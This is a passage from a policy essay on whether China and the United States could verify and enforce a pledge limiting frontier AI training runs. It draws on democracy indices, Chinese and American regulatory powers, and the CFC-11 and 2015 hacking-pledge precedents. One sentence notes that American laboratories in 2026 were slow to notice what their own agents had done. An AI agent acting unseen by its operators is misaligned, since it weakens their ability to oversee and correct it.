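A government can also weaken openness without classifying anything, by pressuring the people who would expose what it does. Several organisations try to measure such changes. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, asks experts on each country, usually five or more per question, to score several hundred features of its political system. It combines some of the answers into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, which gives weight to courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections.

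The American score fell from 0.75 at the end of 2024 to 0.57 at the end of 2025, the country's largest one-year drop since 1789. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries over that period fell by more from the previous year. The project estimates that the 2025 score lies between 0.51 and 0.62. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) ranks the United States 51st among 179 countries, down from 20th.

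The parts of the score that fell most are the ones a rival would care about. They include oversight of the executive by other bodies, legislative investigations into official wrongdoing, and freedom from government efforts to censor the media. The project's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in a single year, to its lowest point in more than a century. Freedom of expression was at its lowest since the end of the Second World War. Election scores hardly changed, partly because experts reassess many of them only in election years.

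Other measures fell much less. Between 2024 and 2025, according to Pew Research Center's comparison, Freedom House lowered its American score from 84 to 81 out of 100 (about 4 per cent), and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its own from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10 (about 3 per cent). The liberal democracy index fell by 24 per cent. The three indices weight different things, so all of them could be reasonable. An analyst in Beijing trying to judge whether Congress would uncover a secret AI programme should pay more attention to the scores for legislative oversight than to any overall rating.

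The press rankings are consistent with the steepest of these declines. Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2026) lowered the United States by seven places in its annual index, to 64th of 180 countries, between Botswana and Panama (Global Investigative Journalism Network [GIJN], 2026). It ranked 17th in 2002, according to Democracy Now!, although the index covered fewer countries then and has since changed its method. TheWrap's *US Drops 7 Spots in Reporters Without Borders’ Press Freedom Report* (2026) lists some of RSF's reasons, including President Trump's calls to arrest journalists, efforts to end federal funding for public broadcasters, and influence over media mergers. Common Dreams' *US Falls to Lowest-Ever Rank on Press Freedom Index* also mentions threats to charge journalists with treason, the offence for which German prosecutors pursued reporters a century ago.

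American newspapers still publish stories that the government dislikes, despite threats of prosecution. V-Dem's 2025 score for the United States, 0.57, is in the range of its scores for the 1960s and 1970s, when The New York Times printed the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and reporters, judges and Congress exposed the Watergate scandal. Major disclosures are therefore still possible at that score. But the 1960s scores were low in large part because Black Americans were kept from voting, which did not stop Congress from investigating a president. For 2025, V-Dem found weaknesses in such investigations and in the government's treatment of the press.

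All of these indices still rate the United States far above China, though none measures the chance that a secret government programme will come to light. For a rival, the speed of the decline may matter more than the current rank. An AI agreement might have to last ten years, and a government that signed one because it trusted American reporters and legislators would be relying on conditions that, by one careful measure, worsened by almost a quarter in a year.

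## What Beijing and Washington can make their AI companies do

To keep its AI pledge, a government has to learn of a company's oversized training run before it is over and be able to stop it. The argument from command depends on authoritarian governments being good at both. China's treatment of its technology companies since 2020 leaves little doubt that Beijing can ruin a company that displeases it, but there is much less evidence that it would learn of a forbidden run in time.

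### Filing a model before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech, decides which AI services the Chinese public may use. Its system began in March 2022 with a registry of recommendation algorithms. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that major platforms must file key details and a self-assessment, and that a big update can trigger a security review. In 2023, the Interim Measures, China's main rules for generative AI, extended filing and security assessment to chatbots and similar services. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

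A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to draw at least 4,000 items at random from its training data and find 96 per cent of them acceptable. The company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. The finished model must give acceptable answers to 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and refuse 95 per cent of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse. Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that, in practice, companies must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter what the model writes.

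These checks apply to training, but they concern content and don't limit how much computing power a run may use. The Interim Measures also exempt models that aren't offered to the public in China. A laboratory could train a model with 10^28 operations, use it only to speed up its own research, and never file it with regulators. Beijing would need a new rule to enforce a ceiling on training runs. It could probably write one quickly, since the Interim Measures went from draft to final text in about three months in 2023.

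### Party committees and one per cent stakes

The Communist Party's charter requires a party cell in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to let the cell operate. Large technology companies have party committees. Some committee members are engineers, so a committee could in principle warn officials about a training run that managers had concealed. It could also help managers conceal one, because its members work for the company and share in its success.

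The state also buys small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021, a company backed by a CAC fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats. In January 2023, a similar investor took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A state-appointed director can ask about spending, which could reveal a large training run because such runs are expensive. But these subsidiaries distribute news and video, which suggests that the state mainly wanted a say over content, and a director chosen for that purpose may not recognise suspicious spending on computing.

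### Chips and public money

Controlling chips comes closest to controlling training, because a company without enough chips cannot start a training run. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered centres less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips. In January 2026, Reuters reported that officials had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in total.

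A ministry that approves such purchases knows a good deal about which companies could break a ceiling. At 40 per cent of their top speed, a common rate in training, 400,000 H200s would need about two years to perform 10^28 operations, so none of the three companies could do it within a year on its share alone. That calculation leaves out chips a company already owns, rents abroad or buys from smugglers, and the smuggled chips would be the hardest for a ministry to count.

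DeepSeek's experience suggests how this pressure works in a laboratory. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while it tried to use Huawei's to run the model. Officials had influenced the choice of hardware for a particular training run, although no registration rule gives them that power. But DeepSeek changed course when their advice proved impractical, and it might have behaved differently if they had given it an order.

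### Passports, foreign deals and exports

In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Beijing went further with Manus, which had moved its headquarters to Singapore before agreeing to sell itself to Meta, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Despite the move, Beijing kept the company's executives in China and blocked the sale.

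Travel limits give officials leverage over the people who could order a training run, though they do not stop the run itself. They also make it harder to expose the government's own violations, because an engineer who cannot leave the country cannot carry evidence to a foreign inspector. In the earlier probability model, travel limits therefore raise *c*, the share of company attempts that the government stops, and lower *d_s*, the rival's chance of learning in time that the government itself has cheated.

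The latest instrument is a draft list of export controls that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 new bans and 26 new restrictions across all fields. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official explanation that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

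Beijing's draft export controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad. They would not apply when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. Such rules could help Beijing keep a pledge not to spread dangerous models, but they would not limit training. Officials may learn a little more about what companies have, because exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

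AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. The authorities therefore hear about at least some models before release, even if from the companies themselves.

### Fines and halted listings

Beijing took its harshest measures in the technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022. On 24 October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the regulators halted a stock market listing that would have raised more than $34 billion for Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites.

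The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after China's internet regulator, the CAC, had urged it to wait. By 4 July, the CAC had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the next month the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for mishandling data. The CAC dated the first violations to June 2015, so one of China's best-known companies had been breaking the rules for seven years before it was punished.

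In July 2021, Beijing also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest providers, dismissed 60,000 people that year, but many tutors kept teaching secretly in private homes. A ban on large training runs should be easier to enforce, because a large run needs a data centre, which is harder to hide than a lesson in someone's home. Still, the tutoring ban suggests that big, visible companies obey first and that officials then have to look for the small ones.

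### Companies that push back

Chinese companies often get rules changed before they take effect. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, gives several examples. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required developers to ensure their training data was true and accurate, but the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve it. An early draft of the security standard would have made companies keep a blacklist of data sources, but later drafts dropped this requirement. In December 2025, the CAC proposed requiring companies that offer AI companions to get separate consent before training on users' conversations. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, predicted that AI companies would object together and that the final text would differ significantly.

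Companies lobby in every country, and their lobbying could weaken an AI pledge without any of them disobeying the government. Beijing would have to turn its pledge into domestic regulations, and companies would try to influence the definitions. For example, they might ask that two training runs count separately unless they share all their data. A rival should therefore read the regulations as carefully as the pledge.

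A refusal to hand over information is more worrying. In 2019, before the crackdown, Alibaba and Tencent would not give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme, according to ChinAI. Ant began sending consumer credit data to the central bank in 2021, so punishment seems to have made at least one company more forthcoming. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that companies have since resisted the National Data Administration's early efforts to list the data they hold. They might be just as reluctant to share their training logs.

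### Many ministries and no clear evaluator

Asia Society finds that no single Chinese body has both the skill to evaluate frontier models and authority over all the risks they pose. The Cyberspace Administration of China is responsible for online content, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for industrial policy and standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission for planning and infrastructure. The police, the intelligence service and the army each have their own interest in AI. Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but cannot give orders to the other ministries.

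China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and laboratories. Some of its members test models, but the network does not. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as American testers do.

How much this matters depends on what Beijing has pledged. Officials can enforce a ceiling on operations by counting chips and reading electricity meters, without judging what a model can do. A pledge to slow down at agreed warning signs, such as the one Wagman prefers, is harder to enforce because someone would have to test the models and judge how much of the research AI was doing. Beijing has not decided who would do that. Xi appears to see a need for something like it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which he called for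 "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control.

Orders from Beijing also pass through local officials, whose careers depend on good figures. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to improve the readings. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a later abuse in Henan province. In 2022, people there who had lost access to their bank savings planned to protest, and local officials stopped them from travelling by turning their pandemic health codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that officials send their superiors whatever numbers will please them, so a state can collect more data and still end up knowing less. Officials in a city that had competed for a big data centre would have their own reasons not to ask what was running there.

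Both abuses came to light. A central ministry uncovered the tampering in Xi'an, and courts jailed several of the officials. In Henan, after depositors complained in public, Zhengzhou city's own discipline commission investigated, counted 1,317 altered codes and punished five officials. Beijing can find out some of what local officials hide, but it may also have to rely on local authorities to investigate themselves.

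Beijing wants its AI companies to succeed. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the government was wary of seeming to overregulate AI because an earlier crackdown had done lasting damage. It had announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund, and the premier had invited DeepSeek's founder to comment on a draft of the government's annual report. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other firms signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry guides. They promised to test their models for severe threats, but put less emphasis on red lines than the mostly Western companies that had signed commitments in Seoul that May. A ministry responsible for both promoting and policing these companies might knowingly let a promising training run finish even if it broke a pledge, which would make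 the violation state-directed.

### What Washington can order

The United States has its strongest powers over what leaves the country. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. But in 2026 it used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because, according to Asia Society, it feared adversaries could get round the model's safeguards. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A broad enough order could therefore keep many of a laboratory's researchers away from a model, which would hinder a training run without forbidding it.

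Washington can also put pressure on a company by refusing to buy from it. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages other contractors from using its products. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel one. Anthropic could fight the government in court, which a Chinese company would have had much less hope of doing.

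During the dispute, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Congress must periodically renew. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it to make companies report any training run above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. The rule gave officials advance notice of training runs but no power to block them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

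Emergency laws probably do not let a president halt a training run. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress had not authorised it. A laboratory ordered to stop training would very likely cite that case. The laboratory might lose if the run involved foreign customers or classified work, but the run could finish before the courts decided.

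State laws don't fill the gap. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. SB 53, passed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

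American authorities can sometimes make a company delete a model it has already trained. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models trained on pictures that users had not properly agreed to share. But the commission acted because Everalbum had deceived its customers, and a company can carry out a training run that is far too large without deceiving anybody.

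The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows more about frontier models than any other federal body but has no power over them. It tests models from five leading companies under voluntary agreements. Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that it can test the model's hacking abilities in secret. CAISI also lacks political protection. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out CAISI's new head in April, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic.

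On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A foreign government would be unwise to trust Washington's AI pledges much more because of this accord.

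### A power that Anthropic wants Congress to create

Anthropic, one of the companies that a power to stop training would bind, has asked for government controls on AI. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Neither proposal would have applied to a model that stayed inside the company.

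Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and outlined a law that would also limit how fast developers may use AI to improve AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. Anthropic had recently voluntarily delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, but no official had clear authority to require such a delay.

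David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models could not. Congress could meet much of this objection by exempting training runs below a threshold, as California does. An exemption would suit a pledge about very large runs better than one about downloadable models because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can modify.

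Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already criticised Amodei's earlier essay from the opposite direction, arguing that Anthropic was a poor choice to set the pace for everyone because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Both critics have reason to be suspicious. A law that makes rivals wait greatly benefits the leader, and Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, which Beijing will have noticed. But the gap in the law exists whatever Amodei's motives are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in another proposed framework. That framework would make testing by CAISI compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran late.

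Congress may act on AI in 2027. A Senate draft from September would let Washington block unsafe models, and Democrats, whose leaders want an AI law, take control of both houses in January. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, warns that the White House may respond coolly, and the president can veto any bill Congress passes.

### Knowing beforehand and punishing afterwards

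| What the government can do | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of a large run beforehand | Partly, through chip approvals and informal talks | Partly, through voluntary agreements |
| Stop a run under way | No specific rule, but companies would probably obey an order | No clear power |
| Stop a public release at home | Yes, through CAC filing | No general power |
| Keep a model from foreigners | Partly, with wider controls in draft | Yes, through export rules |
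| Punish a company afterwards | Large fines, blocked listings and travel bans | Small fines under state AI laws, lawsuits and lost contracts |

The biggest differences are in the power to stop and punish. Punishment can partly make up for the authorities' poor knowledge, because a company that fears ruin may not cheat even if it would probably get away with it. If an illicit model were worth $1 billion to a company and the penalty were California's maximum of $1 million, the authorities would have to catch 99.9 per cent of violators to deter cheating, by the rule Parshall uses. China's written penalties can be just as weak. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the top fine to only 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. But if a company expected to lose $9 billion, as it might if Beijing treated it like Ant, a 10 per cent chance of getting caught would be enough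 to deter it.

Beijing's advantage in deterrence comes largely from penalties that the leadership can impose or waive at will, so a company might hope to be forgiven for a breach that produced the world's best model. Penalties also cannot deter managers who are unaware of a violation, and in 2026 American laboratories were slow to notice what their own agents had done.

The earlier model gave the commanding state a *c* of 0.9 and the open state 0.4. Each figure is the chance that the government learns of an attempt in time, multiplied by the chance that it then stops it. Suppose the commanding government could stop every run it knew about but learned of only 60 per cent of them. Its *c* would be 0.6, and the chance of an undetected violation would rise from 9.9 to 15.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 in the open state. Its total chance of a violation, detected or not, would still be lower, at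 20.8 per cent against 26.2. If *c* is below about 0.74 and the two governments are equally honest, the commanding state has the higher chance of an undetected violation at any level of honesty.

The open state has the opposite problem. Its *c* of 0.4 could come from a government that learns of 80 per cent of attempts but can stop only half of those. If a new law let it stop 90 per cent of the attempts it knew about, *c* would rise to 0.72. The chance of an undetected violation would fall from 8.9 to 6.3 per cent, and the chance of any violation from 26.2 to 17.6. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that Washington's pledge would gain most from a power to stop a run, and Beijing's from a duty on companies to report large runs before they start. That duty would need no new testing laboratory, and the CAC could add the reports to the filings it already collects.

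## Two pledges that tested Beijing's command: a banned gas and commercial hacking

No Chinese rule limits the size of a training run, so nobody has seen how quickly Beijing would catch a company that exceeded a limit. Two older promises offer some evidence. China agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, and in 2015 Xi Jinping promised President Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. To keep these promises, the leadership had to control people far below it, from the owners of small chemical plants to hackers in army units.

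### An excess in the air

CFC-11 was once a standard gas for expanding plastic insulation foam. High in the atmosphere, it breaks up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every country has joined, rich countries stopped making such gases by the mid-1990s, and developing countries, including China, had until 2010. Governments reported almost no production of CFC-11 after 2006. The gas trapped in old foam would leak for decades, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink each year.

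Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions had risen instead. The concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations fell by about 0.85 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but only half as fast from 2015 to 2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. From 2013, autumn air in Hawaii that was rich in CFC-11 also tended to be rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia, a link that had not existed before.

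Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000. More detailed models suggested that changes in high-altitude winds might account for up to half of the increase. Old foam could hardly explain the rest, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

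A year later, a team that included Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea traced much of the gas to China. Its stations, on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, are close enough to detect Chinese pollution before it mixes into the wider atmosphere. The researchers used weather records to trace where the polluted air had come from and calculated which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements. Eastern China had released about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

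That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest remains unexplained because few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia. The measurements also couldn't identify the industry responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

### What the foam makers said

By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in London and Washington, had identified foam makers as a likely source. Its investigators bought chemical samples online and talked undercover to traders and factory executives. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told EIA that most of the industry did the same because the banned gas was cheaper and worked better. Some companies made it themselves, and others bought it from factories in undisclosed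 places.

Beijing may have accidentally created the incentive to use CFC-11. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts EIA's theory that two official policies raised the price of the legal alternative. China tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began to phase out the chemical that many foam makers had adopted in place of CFC-11.

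EIA calculated that China was emitting between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year. The figure fits the global excess, but it relies on sellers' claims, and traders may exaggerate when they tell customers that everyone uses a product. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reports that one factory also claimed local officials warned it before inspections. If that is true, part of the Chinese state was helping to hide the violation, although nothing suggests that the central government knew.

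### Denial, then a crackdown

Yang was present in July 2018 when the treaty's members discussed the findings in Vienna. The Chinese delegation praised the atmospheric research but suggested that scientists could warn governments privately before publishing. It was much harsher about EIA, which it said was spreading "baseless accusations". Officials had followed up on 19 companies EIA had named to them. They said nine showed no sign of CFC-11 and the other ten cases were still open.

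By November, China was admitting that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It described its response in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN's environment programme circulated to the treaty's members. In July 2018, the environment ministry demolished two secret plants, one behind a seafood workshop near the North Korean border. Inspectors then visited 1,172 companies nationwide and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. In May 2019, they found a third plant in an idle workshop at a resin factory.

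The ministry also targeted the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it, as a by-product, so the ministry sent teams to watch all of them daily from June 2019 and ordered them to install meters. Ten makers of a related legal chemical set up a hotline and offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Leo Szilard had suggested paying informants at the accused government's expense, but in China the money came from companies, some of which may have been glad to see illegal competitors closed.

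Officials still denied that the problem was large. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, quotes a centre within the environment ministry, which concluded that significant use of CFC-11 was "impossible" because an industry association had found that sales of legal foaming agents matched the country's output of foam. The association relied on the records of an industry suspected of cheating, much as a ministry would if it judged compliance with an AI pledge from companies' own training reports.

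Within months, the air measurements proved the central government wrong, because emissions could not have dropped so far if there had been little illegal gas to begin with.

| Average emissions, tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise (2008–2012) | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| During the rise (2014–2018 for the world, 2014–2017 for eastern China) | 69,000 | About 15,000 |
| After the crackdown (2019) | 52,000 | 5,000 |

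The world figures come from Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. Each could be off by about 10,000 tonnes. Much of that uncertainty is about how long the gas survives in the atmosphere, and an error there would shift all three figures in the same direction, so the changes are known more precisely than the levels. World emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, give or take 6,000. Eastern China's emissions fell by 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 average, give or take 3,000.

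### How much credit Beijing deserves

Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline, and they rule out the pandemic because emissions had returned to their earlier level before it began. But they attribute only about 60 per cent of the global fall to eastern China, with an uncertainty of 30 points either way. Some of the improvement may have preceded the scandal. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests illegal production was already shrinking in 2017 or early 2018. Central inspectors were touring the provinces in those years to punish all kinds of polluters, and they may have frightened some producers into stopping.

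The three secret plants Beijing found held only 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and enough raw material for perhaps 220 more. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production worldwide averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Yang reads the small size of the plants as a sign that production had not widely resumed, but that is hard to reconcile with the amount of CFC-11 in the air. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, who then stopped out of fear, or they closed others without announcing it.

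The authorities had done no better before the scandal. According to Hou, they seized 84 tonnes in 14 cases between 2010 and the middle of 2018. Eastern China's excess emissions in 2014–2017 alone were about 28,000 tonnes, more than 300 times as much. In terms of the earlier model, the central government had a good chance of stopping violations it knew about but almost no chance of discovering them by itself. The first scientific paper on the rise appeared about five years after the rise began, and emissions returned to their old level less than two years after the paper.

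Yang explains that officials mistakenly focused on about 50 large producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, which had quotas and frequent inspections, rather than on the many small firms in the foam industry. Inspectors could detect CFC-11 in foam ingredients only by testing them, and few had the equipment because nobody expected the gas to return. Frontier AI companies resemble the large chemical producers more closely, since only a few own enough chips for the biggest training runs. Beijing should find them easier to watch than thousands of foam makers, unless a company can split a training run among many small sites.

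It is also unclear how long such efforts last. Chinese crackdowns on pollution have often been short-lived, and state-owned plants with ties to the central government were quicker than others to resume polluting. Eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. That doesn't prove a violation, because factories may still use the chemical as a raw material. Environmental Health News' *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* describes a more recent suspicion about HFC-23, a by-product that treaty members must destroy "to the extent practicable". In 2023, global emissions of the gas were five times what governments had reported, and researchers traced 40 per cent of them to eastern China. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance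 cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026), an official account of China's record, mentions neither HFC-23 nor the CFC-11 scandal.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

The hacking pledge concerned state employees as well as private criminals. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies such as US Steel and Westinghouse. In August 2015, American officials told reporters that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi was due in Washington the next month, and Beijing sent a senior security official to negotiate. The Washington Post later reported that Beijing had also arrested a handful of hackers whom the Americans had identified, but the public never learned what became of them.

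On 25 September 2015, Xi and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies compete. That wording covers roughly the same conduct as a state-directed violation, but it left both countries free to spy for national security. Chinese hackers could steal the personnel files of 21 million Americans, as Washington believed they had recently done, without breaking the new promise.

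The limit therefore depended on why someone stole a file. A jet engine blueprint could help an air force or an aircraft manufacturer, and an investigator who sees it leave a company's network cannot tell which will receive it. An AI pledge that allowed a model to be used for defensive research but not for weapons would have the same weakness.

### Fewer intrusions, or fewer seen

In June 2016, the American security company FireEye published the best-known count of suspected Chinese intrusions before and after the pledge. It covered 72 groups that FireEye believed operated from China or served the Chinese state. FireEye counted the networks these groups were active in each month, using evidence from its own investigations and the systems it monitored for customers. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. In all, FireEye counted 262 intrusions,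 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

The promise can't explain the whole decline, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye suggested several other causes, including the American charges, researchers' publicity about Chinese hacking, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. Xi was bringing scattered military hacking units under tighter control, and at the end of 2015 he put many of them into a new Strategic Support Force. Some analysts believed that army hackers had been stealing secrets on the side and selling them to companies. If so, Xi had a reason to stop them regardless of his promise to Obama.

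The hackers may also have become harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. It described the groups that remained active as more focused and still successful. The number of intrusions is also a poor measure of how much was stolen. The Chinese group APT10 broke into companies that run computer systems for other businesses. One such intrusion can expose dozens of clients, so theft can rise even as the number of intrusions falls.

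Honest compliance and better concealment would thus both have reduced FireEye's count. Suppose a foreign analyst initially considered the two equally likely, and gave such a fall a 90 per cent chance under compliance and a 60 per cent chance under concealment. By Bayes' rule, the fall should raise the analyst's belief in compliance from 50 to only 60 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice would make FireEye's count much weaker evidence than the fall in CFC-11, because a foam maker that hid its barrels still could not hide the gas once it had escaped.

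Other evidence suggested that the theft continued. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the promise. The first attempt came the day after the announcement.

### Washington's verdict and Beijing's denial

American officials took three years to say plainly that China had broken its 2015 pledge. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he accepted that the number of attacks had fallen. The following month, prosecutors charged two men from APT10, who they said had worked with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that their hacking violated the pledge, and Britain and other allies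 supported the accusation.

China's foreign ministry replied that the United States had fabricated the facts, and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. No court has tested the evidence, because the accused men have not stood trial. The United States was also in a trade war with China and had an interest in making China look untrustworthy. Still, the charges named individuals, an employer and methods, and several governments with their own intelligence services endorsed them. A rival could reasonably think a violation likely, but it could not be as sure as it was about the gas.

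Private contractors made it harder to say who was responsible. In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. Outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, but the charges did not accuse the Chinese government. American officials said they had asked Beijing for help with the case and received no meaningful answer. Beijing may have been protecting its own operation, or it may not have wanted to help a rival prosecute Chinese citizens.

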